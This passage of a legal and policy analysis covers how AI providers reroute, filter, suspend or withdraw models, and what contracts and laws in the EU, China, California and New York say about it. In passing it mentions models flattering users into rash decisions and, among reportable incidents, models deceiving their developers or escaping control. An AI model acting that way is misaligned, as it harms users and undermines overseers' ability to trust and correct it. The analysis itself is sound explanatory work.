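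Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic offers vetted researchers access with looser safeguards for that work. It said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch dangerous content, but it gave no figure for how much the classifier missed. The 85% therefore measures how much the filter improved for ordinary users, but it doesn't show whether the change reduced safety.

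Anthropic has also refined its cybersecurity filters. Claude Opus 5, a later model, has a two-stage filter, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The first stage examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags alone don't block anyone. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 allows some searching for vulnerabilities in source code, but that its safeguards are otherwise meant to block the same risky exchanges as before.

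These refinements partly ease the worry that a temporary restriction will become permanent, since the broad biology filter lasted about two months. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to narrow it, because every fallback gave a paying user less than the model could do. A filter that affects only a few small customers may not get the same attention.

### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI has also used rerouting for sensitive conversations. In early September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some of them, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Later that month users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of emotional conversations, and many complained, especially those attached to GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained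 that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which decided message by message and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

Anthropic's fallback sends a risky request to a model that can do less harm with it, while OpenAI's router sent a vulnerable person to a model that OpenAI expected to respond with more care. After a false positive, someone who mentioned a bad day might therefore find that a familiar conversational partner had suddenly changed its tone, rather than become less capable. The router operated in ChatGPT, so it did not redirect requests that businesses made through the API.

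This case is less serious than Fable 5's hidden safeguard because OpenAI had announced the plan. But users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it, and a person in distress may struggle to do that. A small label on the answer would have made asking unnecessary.

### Whether to announce a stricter filter

Anthropic gave a serious argument for secrecy when it reversed its policy. If people can see when a filter acts, they can probe it to find its limits. The provider must then broaden the filter to keep it effective, which blocks more harmless requests, whereas a hidden filter can stay narrow. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives for a time, so openness had a drawback for customers as a group.

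Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* but still thought the decision was a serious mistake. He argued that even if a hidden filter affects only 0.03% of requests, it harms many more users, because they will wonder whether a strange answer is an ordinary error or a deliberate one. He would accept ten times as many visible fallbacks to avoid that suspicion, since the worst outcome of a fallback for the user is an answer from Opus 4.8.

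Secrecy also makes a filter harder to correct. Anthropic relies partly on user reports to find false positives and offers API customers an appeal form, but users can't report or appeal a block they don't know about. A hidden filter may therefore seem more accurate than it is, and outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% estimate. Hidden filtering could also lead a company comparing two models to reject the better one, or a researcher to publish a false result about what Fable 5 can do.

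Mowshowitz also points out, against the critics, that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways that users never see. But that restraint is part of the model a customer tests before buying. A safeguard that weakens only certain answers can go undetected in those tests and then appear in production, where the customer will probably blame its own prompt.

Providers have a strong reason to keep secret a filter's exact rules, or a jailbreak they have not yet blocked, but a much weaker reason to conceal that a filter has acted. A provider could reasonably announce a stricter filter on the day it takes effect, without advance warning if the danger is urgent, and name the subject it covers and the harmless work it is likely to interrupt. Anthropic's June 30 announcement did nearly all of this. It could also have included an estimate of the false-positive rate, which would have helped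 customers plan and revealed little to attackers.

### What a customer needs to be told

When a filter acts on a request, the customer needs to know that it did, why, and which model produced any answer. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's apps show users which model answered them. By default, the API returns a refusal with a category and does not send the request to another model. Customers can choose to turn on that fallback, and the response then records the switch.

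Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that looks only for errors may treat it as a normal answer. An example in the documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows such a response with no content. A customer that doesn't check for refusals might show its end users a blank page and learn about the filter from their complaints. Customers that use automatic fallback to a second model still need to check. Anthropic explains that if the second model is overloaded, the customer gets a refusal with the name of a model to try directly.

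Customers can use the reason for a refusal to decide what to do next. A biology company that sees repeated "bio" refusals can apply for vetted access, while a "frontier_llm" refusal may mean that the customer's work conflicts with Anthropic's terms. Some refusals have no category, and Anthropic tells developers to expect this permanently. The category can also puzzle an innocent user, because the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can therefore cause a fallback. A notice identifying the file or web page responsible would be much more useful to that user than the category "cyber" alone.

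The customer needs to know which model answered because it may have tested only the model it requested. The fallback model can also change. Fable 5's blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August, so a customer that had tested Opus 4.8 as the fallback was by then relying on a different model.

Filters can also affect what customers pay. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-AI classifiers blocked before the model produced any output, but not for those its cybersecurity classifier blocked at that stage. It said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives were rarest in the categories it charged for. A customer can still be charged for a harmless biology request that the filter blocks, and needs to know this before setting its own prices.

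A customer's end users depend on the customer to pass the notice on. Suppose a company advertises its medical information service as running on Fable 5, but its software sends blocked questions to Opus and displays the answers without a label. Its users are then in much the same position as the AI researchers were on June 9, even though Anthropic has told the company everything.

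## Reading the provider's rights in standard contracts

When a customer loses a model overnight, the provider usually hasn't broken any promise in their contract. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers very little about which models they will run or for how long. AWS and Google promise a year's notice before discontinuing a service, with exceptions for legal duties and some kinds of danger. Each exception depends on a few words, which customers need to read before relying on the promise.

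### Finding the clauses and the right version

Three clauses contain most of a provider's powers. The modification clause covers changes to the service and may include a change-notice duty, a promise to warn customers a stated time before changing or discontinuing the service. The suspension clause lists the grounds for temporarily cutting off a customer, and the termination clause sets out how each side can end the contract. The warranty and liability clauses determine what the provider owes when the service gets worse or stops.

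Capitalised terms need checking against their definitions. For example, OpenAI may suspend a customer to prevent a "Security Emergency", but the definition six pages later narrows that power considerably.

Customers also need to read the right version of the contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement replaced its older business terms on May 31, 2025, according to a forum post, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, effective January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the same right to leave from the newer version, and its automated summary lists the need to prevent harm as one ground for suspension. OpenAI kept the May 2025 definition of a Security Emergency in an April 2026 version for the US government, so that definition is probably still current, but a customer in a dispute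 should check its own copy.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* carry no date, so a customer should save a copy on the day it accepts them. The AWS (2026) customer agreement is dated June 1, 2026. A newer version followed on August 14, and according to ConductAtlas (2026), its changes mainly concern which AWS company a customer contracts with. The Google wording comes from terms that Google (2026) supplied to a British government purchasing site in January 2026.

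| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, undated | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or discontinue | 2.3 | No clause | 1.5 |
| Suspend | 8.1, 8.2 | I.3 | 4.1, 4.2 |
| Terminate | 11.2, 11.3 | I.2 | 5.2 |
| Warranty | 12 | L.1, L.2 | 8 |
| Liability | 14 | I.3.b, L.3 | 9 |

Google's duty to give notice is in clause 1.4(e). Customers who buy a model through Microsoft sign Microsoft's own terms, so the other four contracts don't show what Microsoft has committed to.

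The companies can also rewrite their standard terms. AWS's changes can take effect as soon as it posts them, and Anthropic's normally take effect after 30 days. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that it judges material, and it does not apply updates to an order form already signed by both sides unless the law requires the change. The order form also overrides the rest of OpenAI's contract, so it is the natural place for a customer to put a better term. The service-specific terms rank next, above the main agreement. The latest edition of those terms, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated November 13, has no general rule on changing models.

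### The right to change a service

Clause 2.3 lets OpenAI update its services. If an update "materially reduces" what the services can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer who leaves must give 30 days' written notice. The clause sets no time for OpenAI's email, so OpenAI could send it after making the change. The right to leave does not apply to beta features.

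A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims would have only five business days to notice the email, rerun its tests, compare the results and choose another provider. OpenAI treats a notice as given when it sends the email, so the notice period may begin even if the message goes to an account address that is rarely checked.

OpenAI doesn't need a reason for an update under this clause. A rollback, a stricter filter and the removal of one model would probably all count as updates, whether OpenAI made them for safety or to save money. The clause therefore gives OpenAI its most useful power when a model goes wrong, although the clause does not mention safety.

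Anthropic's commercial terms have no comparable clause. They give customers permission to use its services but do not commit Anthropic to keeping any particular model available or to announcing changes. Anthropic publishes retirement dates and states that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but it does so in technical documentation that the terms do not list as part of the contract. The terms also replace all other understandings about the services, so a customer may find it hard to enforce those statements as contractual promises.

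AWS and Google do have duties to give notice of changes. AWS must give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues "a material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer is using. AWS can give less notice if it needs to discontinue the functionality to deal with an emergency or a risk of harm to the services or AWS, to respond to an intellectual property dispute, or to comply with the law. It must then give as much notice as is reasonably practicable. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to 12-month discontinuation notice* (2026) confirms that the emergency exception remained in the August version.

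Google also promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or a material function, or before changing an interface in a way that breaks customers' existing software. It owes no notice of a discontinuation if it supplies a materially similar replacement. Google keeps the right to make changes that the law requires, that address "a material security risk", or that avoid a substantial economic or material technical burden. The last exception is commercial and could cover a model that is safe but has become too expensive to run.

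These duties predate the current market for AI models. According to AWS's *What's Changed* (2026), the company clarified its promise of 12 months' notice in April 2019, when customers mostly relied on it for storage, databases and computing power. A year's notice suits a database that a firm has used for a decade better than it suits a model that its maker retires after a year or two and may find dangerous within days.

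### Promises that were never made

OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom to act quickly under these contracts than AWS and Google do, because they never promised advance notice. AWS and Google did, with exceptions for emergencies or security risks. A customer comparing the contracts could easily mistake those exceptions for greater freedom to act quickly.

A duty to announce discontinuation may also fail to cover a stricter safety filter. The model stays in service and most customers notice little, so AWS could argue that it has discontinued nothing. A firm that sells security testing could reply that the model now refuses requests to find software vulnerabilities, so a material function has been discontinued. The firm's argument is good if the filter blocks nearly all such requests, but weak if it blocks one in ten.

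AWS's separate service terms, in the edition dated May 11, 2026, count upgrades, patches and bug fixes as maintenance (AWS, 2026). AWS must make reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance in advance, but not emergency maintenance. An urgent filter change looks much more like a patch than the end of a service.

OpenAI's wording is better for customers here. A filter can materially reduce what a service does without discontinuing anything, so a severe one should trigger the email and the right to leave. But the contract doesn't define how large a reduction must be to count as material. OpenAI decides whether to send the email, and a customer that never receives one would have to prove the reduction from its own tests.

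### Models bought through a hosting cloud

The 12-month promise may not apply to a customer that uses Claude or a GPT model through AWS. AWS offers other companies' models on its Bedrock service as "Third-Party Content", and by using one the customer accepts that model's own terms. ConductAtlas (2026) found the same sentence in the service terms of October 1, 2026. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that a model's terms may include a licence from its seller.

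AWS promises notice for its own services, and a third-party model is arguably not one of them. The customer can reply that Bedrock is an AWS service and that access to a leading model is one of its material functions. Both readings are reasonable. Even if the customer is right, AWS may end the whole contract immediately if its relationship with a technology supplier expires or forces it to change how it provides that technology. Anthropic could therefore withdraw a model from AWS and leave the customer with no strong claim against either company.

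The rights are clearer for Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product in which Anthropic processes requests outside AWS. AWS may change or discontinue it at any time, with notice only where practicable, and Anthropic's commercial terms govern its use.

### The right to suspend a customer

OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer has broken the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if this is necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but it can act without warning where reasonably necessary. It must also try to keep emergency measures narrow and restore access promptly.

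OpenAI defines a Security Emergency as a use of its services, by the customer or the customer's end users, that could reasonably lead to consequences including a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or legal liability. These consequences can affect OpenAI, the services or someone else. A danger in the model therefore qualifies only if OpenAI can connect it to what this customer or its end users are doing.

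However, the customer need not have done anything wrong. Suppose a model has started to flatter people and encourage rash decisions. OpenAI could probably suspend a company that runs a companion app for lonely people on that model, because this use could reasonably lead to harm. A company that uses the same model to read invoices presents no such risk. To take the model away from both companies, OpenAI would have to rely on its right to change the service.

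Another part of the clause also suggests that it was written mainly for customers who cause trouble. OpenAI agrees to help restore access once it verifies that the customer has "resolved the condition" behind the suspension. A customer can do that by removing an abusive end user or securing a stolen account, but it can't fix a problem in the model's weights.

OpenAI's older *Business Terms* allowed it to suspend access to prevent a credible risk of harm to any third party, whoever caused it. That wording would clearly have covered a dangerous model. The 2025 agreement narrowed this power, perhaps to reassure customers, but OpenAI lost little in practice because it can still change or remove a model under clause 2.3.

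Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", a breach of certain rules by the customer or its users, a legal prohibition, or a material increase in the cost of providing the service. It may also suspend access if one of its own suppliers cuts Anthropic off. Because the cost condition is unrelated to danger, a suspension under this clause is not necessarily a safety measure. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to resume service once the cause is gone, but it has no duty to keep the suspension narrow.

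Like OpenAI, AWS ties suspension to the customer's conduct. It may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's or an end user's use of its services poses a security risk to the services or any third party, could damage other customers' systems, or could expose anyone to liability. It may also suspend customers for fraud, serious breaches, unpaid bills or insolvency.

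An older Google partner contract, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts*, used a narrower version. It allowed automatic suspension when a customer or its end users broke the usage policy in a way that could disrupt Google's services or network, or give intruders access. The suspension had to be as limited and brief as possible. Google's current grounds are broader in at least one respect. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) noted new consequences, including suspension, for customers Google considers a financial or behavioural risk.

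### Whether harm to outsiders counts

Most serious dangers from an AI model threaten people who have no contract with the provider. A model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or encourage a depressed person to stop taking medication. Anthropic's suspension clause uses the phrase "risk to the services", and it is doubtful whether either danger fits that phrase, because the provider's servers keep running normally in both cases.

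Anthropic would have a fair argument about the hospital if the criminal used a jailbreak, since getting past a model's safeguards could count as an attack on the service. The argument fails if the model answered an ordinary question. Anthropic could also say that harm to outsiders soon threatens the service itself because a government may shut it down, as happened to Fable 5 in June 2026. But on this reading almost any bad publicity would be a risk to the services, which would make the other grounds in the clause largely redundant.

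When a clause is unclear, courts often prefer the reading that is worse for the party that wrote it. Anthropic has tried to avoid this rule by stating in its terms that neither side counts as the drafter. An arbitrator, who would decide most disputes under these terms, would then have to interpret an unclear clause without the rule.

AWS's exception to its notice duty refers to "risk of harm to the Services or AWS". Because the phrase includes AWS itself, AWS could argue that a danger to the hospital is also a danger to AWS if the hospital could sue it. Anthropic can't make this argument as easily because its phrase does not mention Anthropic. AWS can also rely on the word "emergency", which a comma separates from the rest of the phrase. Read naturally, the word covers emergencies that affect anyone. An emergency must be urgent, though, and a model that has given slightly poor medical advice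 for months may not qualify.

Google's exception for a material security risk does not specify whose security. It would cover the hospital break-in, and probably a model that helps people make weapons. Flattery and bad emotional advice fit the exception poorly, because few people would call them security problems. OpenAI's definition is the clearest about who is protected, because it expressly includes harm to third parties, but it applies only when the customer's own use creates the risk.

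A provider that cannot meet the conditions of its suspension clause will usually rely on its freedom to change the service. A customer of Anthropic could object that the list of grounds for suspension would be pointless if Anthropic could remove a model for any reason. Anthropic's better reply is that the list concerns one customer's access, whereas removing a model for everyone changes the product. The customer's argument has some support in the text, because I.3 also covers access to "any portion" of the services, but the customer would recover little money even if the argument succeeded.

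### Three cases under four contracts

The differences between the contracts are easier to see when each is applied to the same three events. In the first, a provider discovers that its model gives dangerous advice in ordinary conversations, although nobody has attacked it or broken a rule. In the second, some end users of one customer's product use the model for fraud. In the third, a government bans the service.

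| | The model itself proves dangerous | One customer's users misuse it | A government forbids the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May change or remove the model, with an email if this materially reduces functionality. May suspend only customers whose own use could cause harm. | May ask the customer to suspend the end users, or suspend the customer. Must try to keep an emergency suspension narrow. | May suspend access if the law requires it. |
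| Anthropic | May probably remove the model, having promised no notice. Its right to suspend is doubtful unless the services are at risk. | May suspend all or part of the customer's access, with no duty to keep this narrow. | May suspend access, or end the contract at once, if it reasonably believes the law forbids the service. |
| AWS | May change the service. Needs an emergency, or a risk to itself or its services, to remove a material function without 12 months' notice. | May suspend the customer or the end users immediately upon notice. | Owes no 12-month notice and may end the contract at once. |
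| Google | Owes 12 months' notice of discontinuation unless it supplies a similar replacement or one of its exceptions applies. | Under the older partner contract, could suspend the offending account, to the minimum extent. | May make the changes the law requires without 12 months' notice. |

The contracts deal best with misuse by one customer's users, which their drafters evidently had in mind. Even so, an innocent customer may lose service because of a few end users, since Anthropic can cut off the whole customer. AWS requires customers to suspend an offending end user immediately once they become aware of a violation. A customer therefore needs a way to suspend one user without shutting down its product for everyone else.

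A provider's right to respond to government action depends largely on how formal that action is. OpenAI may suspend access when it is "required to do so by law", which would not ordinarily include a phone call from an official. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law forbids the service. AWS has the broadest right, because it may end the contract to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". However, its grounds for temporary suspension do not include a legal ban, so AWS would have to discontinue the forbidden service or end the contract, even if it expected the ban to last only a week.

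A dangerous model is the hardest case because none of the four contracts addresses it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic can act because they promised customers so little, while AWS and Google can act if the danger is covered by terms written for other purposes. Providers therefore have enough freedom to protect the public in most emergencies, but the contracts don't tell customers what a provider must find before it acts or require it to explain its decision afterwards.

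### Leaving OpenAI with a minimum commitment

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a discount. A customer that leaves under clause 2.3 because OpenAI has reduced the service may still owe the rest of that amount.

Under clause 11.3, any unpaid minimum becomes due immediately when the agreement ends, "except for a termination by Customer for cause". OpenAI does not define "for cause", which usually means ending a contract because the other side has broken it. Clause 11.2 covers that kind of termination separately. Updating the services under clause 2.3 does not break the agreement, so a customer that leaves because of an update has probably not left for cause.

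Suppose a customer has committed to spend $600,000 over a year, in equal monthly payments. After five months, OpenAI introduces a filter and sends the required email. The filter ruins the customer's product, so the customer gives notice in time and leaves at the end of the sixth month, having paid $300,000. On the literal reading, the other $300,000 falls due at once, for a service the customer can no longer use as intended.

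The customer has two replies. First, clause 6.1 makes a minimum commitment non-cancellable except where the agreement specifically permits otherwise, and the customer can argue that clause 2.3 is such a permission. This is the weaker reply, since clause 2.3 lets the customer end the agreement but doesn't mention the commitment, and clause 11.3 deals with exactly that situation. Second, the customer can argue that a right to leave is worthless if leaving costs as much as staying, which is persuasive as a matter of fairness. The wording favors OpenAI, so a customer with a large commitment should settle the point in its order form before signing.

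### What a customer can recover

Even a customer that proves a breach will recover little. Suppose it pays OpenAI a flat $40,000 a month and loses $600,000 in profits when OpenAI suspends its access for 19 days. If the suspension met the conditions in clause 8.2, OpenAI has not breached the contract and probably owes nothing. If the suspension did not meet them, OpenAI's liability is capped at the previous 12 months' fees, $480,000, and excludes lost profits. The customer might recover the fees for the missing days, about $25,000, and perhaps some other direct costs. Neither the cap nor the exclusion applies if OpenAI acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but a provider that suspends a model over a genuine danger is unlikely to have done so.

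Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension on its listed grounds. If it suspends a customer on some other ground, its general limits still apply. These exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute service, and cap everything else at 12 months' fees. The customer in the example therefore could not claim the cost of moving to another provider. Winning the dispute over what counts as a risk to the services would gain the customer much less than it first appears, though statutes may restrict such limits.

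AWS excludes liability for unavailable services, apart from service credits, which are discounts it owes when a service misses its promised availability. It owes no such credits for a suspension under clause 4.1, and the customer remains responsible for fees it incurs during the suspension. This can be expensive on Bedrock, where customers who reserve processing capacity for a fixed term cannot cancel and must pay for the whole term. If a model goes down for everyone, a customer may be able to request a refund under a separate rule in the service terms on charges for unavailable services, depending on how the service's availability agreement defines "unavailable".

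Customers have even less recourse when a government bans the service. OpenAI is not liable for failures caused by governmental action beyond its reasonable control, but this protection does not cover payment obligations. A customer with a minimum commitment could therefore owe the full amount for a period when OpenAI was forbidden to serve it.

Warranties give customers some protection with OpenAI but almost none with Anthropic or AWS. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could use this warranty if a new filter blocked a function described in the documentation, but OpenAI writes the documentation and can revise it the day it installs the filter. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. AWS provides its services "as is".

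OpenAI promises to refund prepaid amounts for unused services if it has to end the agreement because its services may infringe someone's intellectual property. There is no obvious reason to deny customers the same refund when the concern is that a model may hurt people.

### What large customers have negotiated

Companies with enough bargaining power can get better terms, but few outsiders see them. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either side from making public statements about it without written permission, so a bank or insurer that negotiated a longer notice period would need permission to announce it. The best public evidence of negotiated terms comes from government purchasing, where contracts often become public.

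The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a version of the OpenAI agreement on April 30, 2026. Under this version, OpenAI must refund the unused part of any service it discontinues, and an unpaid minimum no longer comes due when the agreement ends. OpenAI may suspend access only for as long as reasonably necessary, and an agency can challenge a suspension for an alleged breach through the government's own disputes procedure. Both sides must sign any material change to the agreement. In an earlier government contract, OpenAI agreed that material updates to its policies would not bind the customer without the customer's consent.

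OpenAI was therefore willing to drop several of the standard terms that hurt customers most, at least for a buyer as large as the US government, whose purchasing rules prohibited some of those terms anyway. A private company may get less, but it could reasonably ask for the refund and the removal of the payment rule, since OpenAI has already accepted both.

The government also obtained a much stronger protection in an addendum, under which a material reduction in OpenAI's services takes effect for the government only with the prior consent of an authorised representative. The addendum has no safety exception. OpenAI can still suspend access when the law requires it or when an agency's own use creates a Security Emergency, as defined in the standard agreement. But if a model proved dangerous and the agency's own use posed no risk, OpenAI might need consent before adding a strict new filter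 or withdrawing the model.

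## What the law requires and what it forbids

A contract sets out what a provider and its customer owe each other, but it does not bind regulators or stop injured third parties from suing. A provider with a faulty model therefore has to ask whether any law requires it to act, what it will be liable for if it does nothing, and whether the law limits its contractual right to change the service.

### The duty to correct in the European Union

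Article 20 of the EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to correct an AI system that breaks the law. A company with reason to believe that its high-risk system violates the Act must "immediately" bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. It must also inform the businesses that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must investigate the causes at once and tell the authorities.

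This duty will often fall on the customer rather than the model's developer. High-risk systems are mostly products for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. If a firm uses a GPT model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the tool's "provider" under the Act, and OpenAI is the supplier of a component. If the model begins to mark down older applicants, the firm must correct or disable the tool, though only OpenAI can repair the model. If a contract kept the faulty version unchanged for two more months, the firm's only lawful option might be to disable the tool.

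The duty does not apply yet. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for uses such as hiring. An annotated copy of *Article 20* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

National authorities already have some power to intervene. Since August 2, 2026, Article 79 of the EU AI Act has required an authority to evaluate any AI system it has sufficient reason to think dangerous. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

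A system can also be dangerous without breaking the Act. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority demand changes even to a high-risk system that complies, but it does not cover ordinary chatbots. A chatbot that flatters people into rash decisions, as GPT-4o did, may harm their health without breaching any specific requirement, and a national authority would then struggle to order a correction under either article.

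"Withdraw" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching new buyers, while recalling it means taking it back from existing users or disabling it for them. For a hosted model, the difference is whether the provider blocks new accounts or existing ones.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has been able to enforce the rules on them since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. "Request" sounds optional, but the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for ignoring one, whether intentionally or through negligence. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover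 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The procedure is too slow for an emergency. The Commission's AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* then lets it demand access to the model, including source code, through the API or other technical means. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to matter across the EU. Before fining a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply.

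The clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, as every request under Article 93 must be. Read literally, the Commission could request a withdrawal without the evaluation it needs before requesting a better filter. A provider would probably argue that a withdrawal cannot be appropriate until someone has examined the model, and that seems the more sensible reading.

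For now, the European Commission prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a provider offers to fix a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks this could work well if the AI Office uses it early, but doubts that the office has enough staff.

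Most leading providers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. They also agree to file a first report within days of learning that their model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

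A business that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. This may help a customer whose provider is ignoring a danger, but it is of little use to one whose provider added a filter without warning, because the relevant articles do not entitle customers to a stable model. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

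### Stable service and prompt repair in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, give companies that serve the public two duties that can conflict. Article 13 requires safe, stable and continuous service. Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it promptly, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities.

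An earlier draft gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat the content. The final text has no such deadline. It also dropped the draft's fines and officials' power to end a service permanently, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials start with warnings and orders to correct the breach. They can order a suspension if the company refuses or the breach is serious.

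The measures do not prioritize either stability or correction. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, suggests how a company can manage both. Under the standard, companies should deal promptly with safety problems found during service, partly through targeted retraining, and repeat their own safety assessments after important updates. They should also keep backups and recovery plans for their models so that business can continue. A company with a tested backup can roll back to it instead of shutting down. But this is a recommended standard, and the Georgetown University centre that translated it considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts.

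Chinese regulators also use "safety" more broadly than the other authorities discussed here. The standard's list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and includes discrimination and breaches of business ethics. A provider in China may therefore have to correct a model urgently over political speech that would trigger no duty elsewhere.

### Reports after an incident in California and New York

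California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The law does not require them to switch the model off. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

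Few faults would require a report under the law. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Its critical safety incidents also include some cases of stolen weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's antisemitic posts would have required a report.

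SB 53 can turn a company's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it will respond to critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer doesn't follow it. A promise in the framework to withdraw a model under stated conditions is therefore enforceable. This gives developers a reason to keep such promises vague, which may partly explain why OpenAI's framework describes a process without committing to particular steps.

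The law is unlikely to delay an urgent repair. It requires a transparency report for new models and substantially modified versions, and the developer can publish the report at the same time as the release. Brookings describes the requirement more broadly, as a report due before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. Both laws leave the decision to suspend a model with the company.

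| Rule | Who must act | Deadline | Can it take a model or product out of service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | The maker of a high-risk system, often the customer | Immediately | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The company that the national authority names | 15 working days at most | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model's provider | None stated | Yes |
| China's 2023 measures | A company serving the public | "Promptly" | Yes, by an order to suspend |
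| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Report in 72 hours | No |

### The cost of leaving a fault in place in Europe

If no regulator has ordered a correction, the main legal pressure on a provider is the risk of lawsuits from people its model injures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) increases that pressure. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and defines software as a product, including software accessed through the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless.

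Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 of the new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from something still within the maker's control, including a software update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Article 4 defines control to include the ability to supply updates. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can update it at any time, so it has this control for as long as the model is in service.

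The directive makes the provider pay compensation if the lack of an update hurts somebody, but it does not order anyone to issue updates. Makers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes it. The defence does not cover a fault that the provider has already found.

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not compensate a business for lost profits, so a business customer cannot use it to recover profits lost because a model was suspended. The preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health column in it gave harmful advice. A provider will argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is likewise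 only information. The injured person can reply that the newspaper printed a columnist's words, while the chatbot's answer came from malfunctioning software. I find no settled answer in the directive, and the same court will probably have to decide.

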